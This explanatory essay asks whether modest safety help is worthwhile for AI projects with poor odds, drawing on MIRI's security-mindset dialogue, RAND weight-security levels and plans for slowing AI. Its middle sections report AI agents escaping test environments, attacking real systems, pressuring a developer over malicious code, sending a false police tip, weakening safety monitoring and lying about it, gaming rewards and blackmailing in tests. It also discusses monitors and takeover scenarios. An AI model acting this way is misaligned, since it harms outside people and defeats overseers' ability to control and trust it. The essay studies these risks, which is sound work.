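The number of opportunities affects which option is better. Suppose humanity's odds of survival start at one in a million, and it chooses between two options in every round. The safe option doubles the odds. The risky option has a 50% chance of multiplying them by five and a 50% chance of reducing them to zero. In a single round, the risky option is better, giving an average survival chance of 2.5 in a million, compared with two in a million for the safe one. Over 20 rounds, always choosing the safe option gives a 51% chance of survival, while always choosing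 the risky one gives about one in a million, because the gamble has to succeed 20 times in a row. Always choosing the safe option is the better of these two policies if there are ten or more rounds.

Yudkowsky's advice is therefore right if many rounds are left and wrong if only a few are. This is a problem for his argument, because the essay suggests that time is short and that few useful projects will appear. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) describes a similar mismatch between theory and practice in gambling. The Kelly criterion is optimal over an infinite horizon in which the gambler reinvests everything and is offered the same bets each time. Real gamblers can't meet these conditions, but they use versions of the rule anyway.

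The second condition may also fail. If governments might later agree on a treaty that adds ten percentage points to the probability of success whatever the odds were beforehand, a few early doublings of very low odds matter little by comparison, and it would be better to work on the treaty.

The commenter who had raised the lottery problem also questioned the first condition, because someone who expects to gain many bits should already be more hopeful. If nine fivefold gains in the odds are on the way, the chance of survival today is 66%, not one in a million. Yudkowsky could answer that he expected only a few gains and plenty of bad news, but then he would have less reason to rely on a rule for the long run.

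### Playing to your outs

Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but objected to its name. He found "dying with dignity" depressing, and searching for the phrase brought up articles about terminally ill people ending their lives. He preferred "play to your outs". Eli Rose, with whom he had discussed the essay, knew that phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. It means still trying to win when winning is unlikely.

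Ladish thought most of the work might be looking for outs, such as new approaches to alignment, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would gain time. He didn't mean that people should bet everything on one clever scheme. He thought a successful plan would probably need several things to go right, so it was reasonable to work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely.

Some readers found Ladish's version much more motivating, while others thought that facing probable death early would leave people calmer and more ready to act in a crisis. One reader had needed a period of mourning but didn't want to feel that way during everyday work, and suspected that many people would do best to absorb Yudkowsky's warning first and then follow Ladish. Ladish worried more about discouragement. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that hearing Yudkowsky say all plans would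 fail had hurt their motivation.

One critic doubted that the strategy would work for a large group, because a hundred people without shared leadership may get in each other's way if each pursues the paths to success they can see. Another pointed out that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the advice could be harmful even if very few readers took it as permission for something drastic. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

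A third critic noticed that in a card game the narrowest win is better than any loss, so a losing player can ignore everything except the chance of winning. In life, a painful measure might be worth taking if it improves humanity's chance by two percentage points but not by 0.02 percentage points, even if no other option would improve it more. Counting bits has the same weakness, because going from one in a million to two in a million counts as a full bit, however painful the measure.

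One reader suggested that Ladish's version could avoid the lottery objection, since a player who wants to win maximises the probability of winning. But the player needs some idea of what the outs are. Another reader, who preferred Yudkowsky's version, compared the situation to software with bugs that nobody can locate, where the best thing to do is tidy up the code. Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs at the time. He was working on things that an out might require, which in practice is much like tidying up.

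## What the record of AI projects shows

Counting progress in bits can't show whether a real project is progressing. By late 2026, the leading AI companies had published enough about their own failures for outsiders to judge how closely these companies resemble Mr. Topaz's.

For an AI company, security can mean stopping thieves from copying its models or making the models behave safely. A company may be much better at one than the other.

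### Keeping thieves out

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that a company could expect to keep out:

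| Security level | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The report also identifies 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that one of the report's authors runs.

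The levels work like the earlier comparison between a passing thief, a gang and a government. A company that moves from level 2 to level 3 is much more likely to stop a crime syndicate, but about as unlikely as before to stop a state that has made the theft a priority. A bank can reimburse its customers after a theft, but nobody can take back a copied file. Delaying the theft still helps, because newer models will eventually make the stolen one less valuable.

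Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached, because companies don't publish this, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. The talk also notes that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Level 5 was evidently still a goal in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only the first revision of the requirements for it, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by one of the RAND report's authors, calls for a national effort to reach it.

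Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a stricter standard with Claude Opus 4 to make model weights harder to steal, according to a company announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response, nearly all of which Mr. Topaz would have refused. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features.

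Anthropic doesn't give a RAND security level for the result. It probably has a fair chance of stopping criminals and a much lower chance of stopping a determined state. Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate AGI project is that a major government can't quietly steal its work without an unusual effort, which would require at least level 4.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the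 test.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes within OpenAI earlier, to May. In their post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which marks a year since the book of that name, they complain that the company gave only a partial account at the end of July. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and according to Information Age the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

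OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it had access to the open internet.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed some. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

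The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model pressed a real developer to approve malicious code.

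In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some on US government websites. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

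The changes didn't end the problem at OpenAI. ABC News reported on 20 October that agents there had recently taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied doing so.

### Mr. Topaz or a partly competent project

The leading AI companies, unlike Mr. Topaz, employ people to look for what might go wrong, and some of them publish the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its conclusions could be wrong, such as dangerous tendencies changing suddenly as models grow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents an outside assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies took part.

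Anthropic also accepted delays before any public failure forced it to, which Microsoft had not done before 2002. In February 2026, it threw away three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments (the practice tasks on which models earn rewards) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as letting a model cheat, and put those back only after fixing them.

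But these companies also made mistakes that Coral would recognise. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The case that the tests were safe therefore rested on an assumption that nobody had reliably established. Anthropic's spring security work had also mostly left out tests run by outside partners, which is where the weakness was.

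One of Anthropic's new rules reflects more secure thinking. Partners should now tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access. That instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the environment. Like the hashed password file, the rule removes an assumption, although Anthropic adopted it only after the assumption had failed.

Critics disagree about how much credit such changes deserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He discusses several complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Another is that Anthropic told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that the incidents were due to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

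Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety. He also argued that a careful company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. That gives a careful company a reason to keep pace with careless ones, similar to Mr. Topaz's reason for hurrying.

The companies therefore fit the description of a partly competent project much better than that of Mr. Topaz, at least where their records are public. Anthropic has published more detail than most, and a less detailed public record doesn't show that another company is equally careful or has had fewer incidents.

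### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic concluded in its risk report that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR gave its opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

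They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

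The absence of catastrophe doesn't show that alignment has succeeded, because a badly aligned model also poses little risk if it can't do much harm. If limited ability is what keeps people safe, that protection will weaken as models improve, and it may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much better access to Anthropic's data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

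However, METR's review doesn't put Anthropic at the bottom of the curve. It found the case for safety weak, which leaves open whether the models are safe. An observer who accepts the review is in much the same position as Amber was when she averaged over two possible chances for Mr. Topaz, and modest help may still be worthwhile.

### Improvements that researchers have measured

Small improvements do show up in test results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to research ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for training a small open model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program then scored the model on several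 benchmarks. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, using the scores to decide what to try next.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

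Most of the gains were partial. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Improving the score on a single benchmark didn't produce a method that worked elsewhere. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a behavioural audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

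Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied whether such gains carry over to different situations. Their tests give Claude a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. They then compared several kinds of training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Improvement in the odds |
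|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% | 1.6 times |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | 22% | 3% | 9 times |
| Conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | 22% | about 1% | 28 times |
| Documents about Claude's principles, and stories of well-behaved AIs (blackmail test only) | 65% | 19% | 8 times |

By this measure, three of the four methods did better than the fivefold improvement Coral expected from her tips.

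The advice conversations are the most interesting case because they hardly resemble the test. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks. A much larger set of examples modelled on the test also brought misbehaviour down to about 1%, but it took 28 times as much text, and the resulting model did worse on a separate audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on cases like the test risky because it can make a test stop detecting a problem that is still there.

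*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and one other released model on cases like the test, so Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence of good character. Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Later work gives more reason for caution. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes four other ways leading models misbehave, with examples that include altering records and hiding a code change. Kutasov and colleagues had found some training that carries over well to new situations. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".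 Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The best evidence that ordinary work, such as removing flawed training environments, prevents serious misbehaviour comes from an experiment by Anthropic. It trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Removing flawed environments therefore probably matters a good deal, even though Anthropic's removal process was imperfect and its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings.

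### One untested case or many small harms

Suppose that success depends on how a future AI system behaves in a single situation that nobody can test beforehand, such as its first real opportunity to take control from people. Suppose too that there is some chance, g, that the behaviour researchers see in tests carries over to that situation, and that the system otherwise fails. If it misbehaves in a fraction t of tests, its chance of success is

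g × (1 − t).

Cutting t from 22% to 1% looks like a large improvement on a graph of test results. If g is 50%, the chance of success rises from 39% to 49.5%. If g is 1%, it rises only from 0.78% to 0.99%, and Coral could reasonably be unimpressed. Raising g from 1% to 10% would then be worth far more than any further improvement in the test score, which is why it matters so much whether training carries over.

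The system is less likely to succeed if it gets many such opportunities and has to behave well every time. With 1,000 opportunities and a 1% failure rate at each, its chance of success would be about one in 23,000, as in the model that counts fatal flaws. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% would raise the chance to 37%.

The same test results are more encouraging if harms are graded and people can correct mistakes. If every failure does a similar, limited amount of damage, cutting the failure rate from 22% to 1% prevents about 95% of the damage. Engineers can also learn what to fix from the remaining failures.

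MIRI's researchers expect the first kind of world. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with anything like today's methods should be expected to cause human extinction. An AI that surpasses people in every respect, including militarily, wouldn't have to let them correct it, so making it somewhat less misaligned would have little value.

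The incidents of 2026 belong to the second kind. A spam tip to the police did much less harm than an attack by 700 agents, but people survived both, investigated them and changed how they trained and tested models. Correction was often slow, though. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and the Australian government learned of the June breach about three months later. Such delays are tolerable only while the agents can't do anything irreversible in the meantime.

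In its risk report, Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers any catastrophe from that source likely to be mitigated. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, it relies mostly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. It considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if such misalignment does exist.

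AI safety in 2026 therefore looks like a matter of degree, but it could become all-or-nothing once a system can resist correction. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger takes a similar view of the timing in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought most language models at the time were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

Even that change wouldn't prove Coral right about small improvements. A project with one irreversible attempt might still have a 50% chance of succeeding, and small improvements would then help a lot.

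### What would settle it

Falling failure rates on tests would be much better evidence if serious incidents also became less frequent. Researchers could compare the two across several generations of models, counting incidents per million hours of agent work. If test results kept improving while incidents stayed as frequent, the gains would probably be narrow. This comparison would require consistent records from every company. METR's president made a related point to the US Senate after the Hugging Face attack, saying that policymakers needed reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

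Models might also behave well only when they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in investigations by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but that the two organisations disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated was responsible. Cotra warns that training may only have taught models to game alignment benchmarks. If the improvement disappeared whenever researchers removed the signs of a test, it would help very little in the untested case. If it persisted, g would probably be higher than Coral would expect.

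Another clue is whether one repair also prevents failures it wasn't meant to fix. The 80 flawed environments produced several kinds of misbehaviour at once, which suggests that some failures share a cause and that removing it could be worth many bits. If new failures instead kept appearing at the same rate after each repair, that would support Coral's view. The four further failure modes on Anthropic's blog don't yet show this, because researchers also find more problems when they look harder.

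Predictions would be a stricter test. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI forecaster to predict the next generation's failures from information about earlier models. If its forecasts stayed accurate through large jumps in ability, that would be good reason to expect alignment gains to carry over to the next jump. Repeated surprises, especially failures that no earlier model had shown, would support Coral's argument.

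The forecasts would have to cover problems that people don't already know how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that alignment research by AI could contain errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in a misaligned system. In that case the test results would be excellent, and the failure would appear only in the situation that mattered.

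## What the argument implies for where to put effort

Even if Coral is right about Mr. Topaz's chances, it doesn't follow that Amber should give up on him. A tiny gain is a reason to stop helping only if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Yudkowsky's later advice to count bits gives a way to measure work when the odds are bad, but it doesn't show which work to choose.

The comparison looks easy when Coral contrasts Mr. Topaz's project with one that has a 15% chance of success, because multiplying the odds by five adds about 80,000 times as much probability to the second project. If giving the tips takes an hour, one hour at the better project does as much good as 80,000 hours, roughly a forty-year career, spent visiting projects like Mr. Topaz's.

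But the better project has to exist and be open to help, and its success has to matter as much as the other project's. Amber knows of only one drone company, Mr. Topaz's. If secure drones were worth a trillion dollars instead of a billion, a gain of four in a million would be worth $4 million, and she should buy it if she had no better use for the money. So she needs to know what else she could do with the money.

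### Amber's other options

Coral thinks Mr. Topaz is the wrong person to run the company. If a new leader would raise its chance of success to 15%, a campaign to replace him would need only about one chance in 37,500 of working to be worth as much as the tips. A failed campaign would probably end any chance that he would listen to advice, but given his odds, that would be a small loss.

Choosing the replacement is difficult because Amber would have to recognise somebody with security mindset, and Coral doubts she can do that without help from an expert like Schneier. If she picked somebody else without security mindset, she would gain nothing by replacing Mr. Topaz.

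Funding a rival has the same problem and can also do harm. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral warns that Amber's investor friends would by default put another Mr. Topaz in charge, which would make it harder for anyone honestly trying to be first with secure drones to compete. Coral also thinks a careful rival would need far more resources than Mr. Topaz has, or some other major advantage, because security takes time.

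Competition can't lower Mr. Topaz's chances much, but it could greatly lower a better project's chances. If the same pressure made a careful team's odds ten times worse, its chance of success would fall from 15% to 1.7%. A careless rival therefore does most of its harm to more careful projects. Dario Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier is similar to Amber's case for a safer rival. It depends on the assumption that the careful company does the others at least as much good by improving them as harm by hurrying them.

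Amber could instead look for an existing project on the steep part of the curve. Such a project may already have good advisers, in which case her help would improve its odds by much less than a factor of five. But if the project has a 15% chance of success, improving its odds by just 0.003% is worth as much as everything Coral could do for Mr. Topaz.

A partly competent project would be a stronger candidate for Amber's help. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, a fivefold gain is worth about as much as a 3% relative improvement in the chance of the project at 15%. She might reasonably choose the weaker project if the stronger one already had all the advice it could use.

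### Stopping the project

When Coral learns that the company couldn't reimburse its customers after a major loss, she agrees with Amber that failure would be terrible and adds that the world would be better off without the company. In that case, an insecure project is worse than no project.

Suppose that secure drones would do a billion dollars' worth of good, that insecure drones would do a billion dollars' worth of harm by ruining the market, and that having no drones counts as zero. Amber can either give tips that multiply the odds of success by five or make an effort that has a 1% chance of stopping the project:

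| Chance of success | Value of the tips | Value of a 1% chance of stopping the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $8,000 | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $8 million | $10 million |
| 1% | $76 million | $9.8 million |
| 15% | $638 million | $7 million |

With these invented figures, the two options are equally good when the chance is about one in 800. Amber should try to stop the project if the chance is lower and help if it is higher. So for someone who is sure a project is at the bottom of the curve, Coral's argument supports opposing the project more than ignoring it.

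This assumes that nobody equally careless would take Mr. Topaz's place. If a competitor launched similar drones a month later, stopping Mr. Topaz would gain only a month. The same problem arises with AI companies, which is why people who want to stop them usually want an agreement that covers all of them.

### MIRI's move from research to a halt

MIRI has changed its mind about where to put effort. When the dialogue came out in 2017, MIRI was starting an engineering-heavy programme of alignment research. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares judged that the programme had largely failed. In 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI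 wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later.

Bourgon gave two main reasons for focusing on policy. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and during 2023 the public and policymakers had responded to warnings much more sensibly than MIRI expected. He thought a policy effort was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. A colleague dissented in the same announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that technical work could support regulation.

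In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares went further, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. If so, it hardly matters whether a careful or a careless company builds it, just as it hardly matters whether Mr. Topaz's chances are one in a million or five in a million. But they also said the situation wasn't hopeless, because nobody had built such an AI yet and people could still prevent it.

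By the end of 2025, MIRI was raising money to expand its communications and governance work, which included a draft of an international agreement. It still supported a small amount of alignment research.

Bourgon changed course because, of two plans with poor prospects, one had come to look worse and the other better. He didn't cite the logistic curve as a reason. His decision is compatible with Coral's advice about triage, and anyone who places every AI company at the bottom of the curve could reach the same conclusion, but it doesn't depend on her argument. If a small chance of success were enough to rule out a plan, it would have ruled out the halt as well. "Very unlikely" could mean a 2% chance, and a plan with a 2% chance is a much better use of money than one with a one-in-a-million chance.

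### Wanting a slowdown at better odds

Other people want to slow AI down without believing that its developers' chances of success are close to zero. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the "AI 2027" forecast, published a detailed proposal called *AI 2040*. It recommends Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China that bans runaway growth in AI ability. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the proposal, write that superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, after a cautious decade spent on alignment and other safeguards. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it altogether.

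*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects estimates from this plan's authors for the plan and its alternatives. In Plan C, the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and devote at least 1% of their resources to safety. Eli Lifland estimates that the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI is 72% under Plan A, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. He is unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

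The 25% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D is on the steep part of the curve. By Lifland's estimates, both a slowdown and modest safety work if the race went ahead would be very valuable. If one group makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, it adds 0.47 points to the overall chance of avoiding a takeover. If another group improves the odds under Plan D by a tenth, it adds 1.8 points if Plan D happens. Lifland gives Plan D a 25% probability, so the second group adds about 0.46 points overall, almost exactly as much as the first.

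If the chance under Plan D were one in a million instead, the second group's work would be practically worthless, while the first group's would be worth 0.72 points. The case for a slowdown is strong from either starting point, but whether people can neglect safety work inside the racing companies without losing much depends on Coral's argument.

MIRI's aim is closer to what the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, an indefinite halt. Hamamoto reports that the authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. But they prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade. The race would then start again, and alignment research would have made less progress because researchers would have had only older models to study.

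Yudkowsky and Soares would instead like people to use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter humans can solve alignment. The value of a halt therefore depends on how long it lasts, what people can do in the meantime, and how bad the odds are without it.

### Karnofsky's case for modest help

Holden Karnofsky used Coral's image of a logistic curve when he argued for "success without dignity" in 2023. He didn't think humanity was stuck at the bottom of the curve, and he put humanity's chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than about 10% even without much growth in the field.

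The success Karnofsky imagines has two stages. First, companies build AI systems of roughly human ability that don't try to deceive or overpower their supervisors. He thinks danger is likely by default, but that fairly ordinary training might be enough to prevent it. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing may already have a good idea of what it means to do what its supervisor intends, and a little more training might make it act on that idea. Companies could also use simple checks, such as training some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous, or searching for situations in which a model misbehaves.

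In the second stage, these safe systems outnumber dangerous ones and do much of the remaining work. They might find a way to align more capable successors without using many resources, or produce such clear evidence of danger that governments impose strict controls. They might also become so good at fixing security flaws that people could contain even very capable AI.

Karnofsky takes several objections seriously. AI might improve so quickly that the first stage hardly happens, or it might be very hard to build capable systems without ambitions of their own. A few dangerous systems might also be able to cause a catastrophe even if greatly outnumbered. He considers each of these less than 50% likely. If each had an independent 45% chance of being true, and any one would be fatal, there would still be a 17% chance that none was true. Coral would probably object that this leaves out problems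 nobody has thought of yet.

Later evidence is mixed. Karnofsky was somewhat reassured that reinforcement learning played only a small part in training the best models of the time. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and Anthropic's trouble in 2026 with a model that gamed its rewards suggests he was right. His hope that AI would help repair insecure software looks more plausible now that Claude has written security proofs for existing libraries.

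In his experience, even successful organisations look like a disaster from close up, and he expected AI companies' security, alignment methods and standards all to have holes. He argued that these holes don't make failure certain, just as someone sleeping under a mosquito net with holes won't necessarily get malaria.

Karnofsky's practical conclusion is nearly the opposite of Coral's. People who think only a miracle can save them will try to buy time and look for a few brilliant researchers. Karnofsky thinks alignment research, security, monitoring and standards all help a little, as does less glamorous work such as communicating well and earning regulators' trust. He suspected that some people preferred to think only a miracle would help because it let them avoid public relations. MIRI has since made that kind of work its priority, though it remains far more pessimistic than he was.

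### The odds each side starts from

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and another of AI 2040's authors, has published estimates for a range of situations. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by how much political will there is:

- **Plan A.** Strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work.
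- **Plan B.** The US government secures one to three years.
- **Plan C.** The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months.
- **Plan D.** A small team inside a mostly uninterested company works with limited computing power.

Plan E has even less support. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. For AI 2040, which defines the plans slightly differently, he estimated about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D.

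By these figures, moving from Plan E to Plan D multiplies the odds of success by 3.7 and raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. Moving from Plan D to Plan C multiplies the odds by 3.3 and adds 25 points. Both multiples are smaller than the fivefold improvement that Coral considered worthless for Mr. Topaz. Greenblatt advised people to concentrate on Plans C and D, which need much less political will than Plan A.

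The two sides begin from extremely different odds:

| Estimate | Chance of success | Gain from multiplying the odds by five |
|---|---|---|
| Coral, on Mr. Topaz | 1 in a million | 0.0004 points |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, on AI built with current methods | Close to zero (no figure) | Close to zero |
| Karnofsky, with little growth in the field | More than 10% | 26 points if it is 10% |
| Kokotajlo, on Plan D | 10% | 26 points |
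| Lifland, on Plan D | 25% | 38 points |
| Greenblatt, on Plan D | 55% | 31 points |

Kokotajlo is a pessimist by most people's standards, yet a fivefold improvement would raise his estimate of the chance of success almost as much as it would raise Greenblatt's. The important disagreement is between a 10% chance and practically none. Someone unsure which is right should average over the possibilities, and the higher estimates will then account for nearly all of the value of modest help.

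None of these people can show that their figure is correct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 contest for AI forecasts. That is a good reason to take his near-term forecasts seriously, but it is weaker evidence for his estimate of takeover risk, because forecasters have not yet had the chance to learn from their errors about takeover.

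### Ten people at a careless company

A company that is both careless and in a hurry is the hardest place for modest help to work. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, imagines such a company in his January 2025 post *Ten people on the inside*. It claims to care about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do, but they have little political influence and can continue their work only as long as the company finds it easier to let them than to fire them.

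Shlegeris thinks these ten people could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful. Their safety measures would have to require few resources and not make anyone else's job harder, or the company would drop them. He imagines the team having about 3% of the company's computing power. Researchers elsewhere could help by developing methods that such a team could easily adopt.

This partly avoids Coral's objection to advisers, because Shlegeris's ten people do most of the work themselves and choose changes they don't have to argue for. Their success then depends on whether any useful changes are that easy to accept.

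One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, thought almost no safety measures would avoid making work for other people at the company, because even asking another team for information does so. A possible exception was a monitor that reviews the actions of a company's AI systems afterward. The commenter also expected the team to get about 0.3% of the computing power, not 3%, but agreed that it could do useful work with that. Ten randomly chosen safety researchers might also lack the political skill to get anything adopted. One of Shlegeris's supporters conceded that at least some of the ten would need an unusual amount of it.

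Shlegeris doesn't say how much the ten people would reduce the risk, and the benefit depends heavily on how large the risk was to begin with. If the company had a 25% chance of avoiding disaster, improving its odds by a tenth would add 1.8 percentage points, a large gain for ten people to make. If its chance were one in a million, the same improvement would add almost nothing. His claim that ten people are much better than none is plausible for a company with Greenblatt's odds, but it is no reason to think that a careless company has odds that good.

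### Advice that only reassures

At the end of MIRI's dialogue, Amber suggests phrasing the advice so cleverly that Mr. Topaz will want to hear it. Coral replies that she could certainly find something he would like. It would sound related to drone security and cost him very little, but leave the drones insecure. Amber would feel that Mr. Topaz was on her side and stop worrying until the drones reached the market.

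Mr. Topaz already knows how to sound concerned about safety. When the press began speculating about rogue drones, he told his investors that he cared deeply about the ethics of drone safety and had discussed it at length over lunch. If a security expert gave him a few harmless tips, he could mention those, which would sound more impressive.

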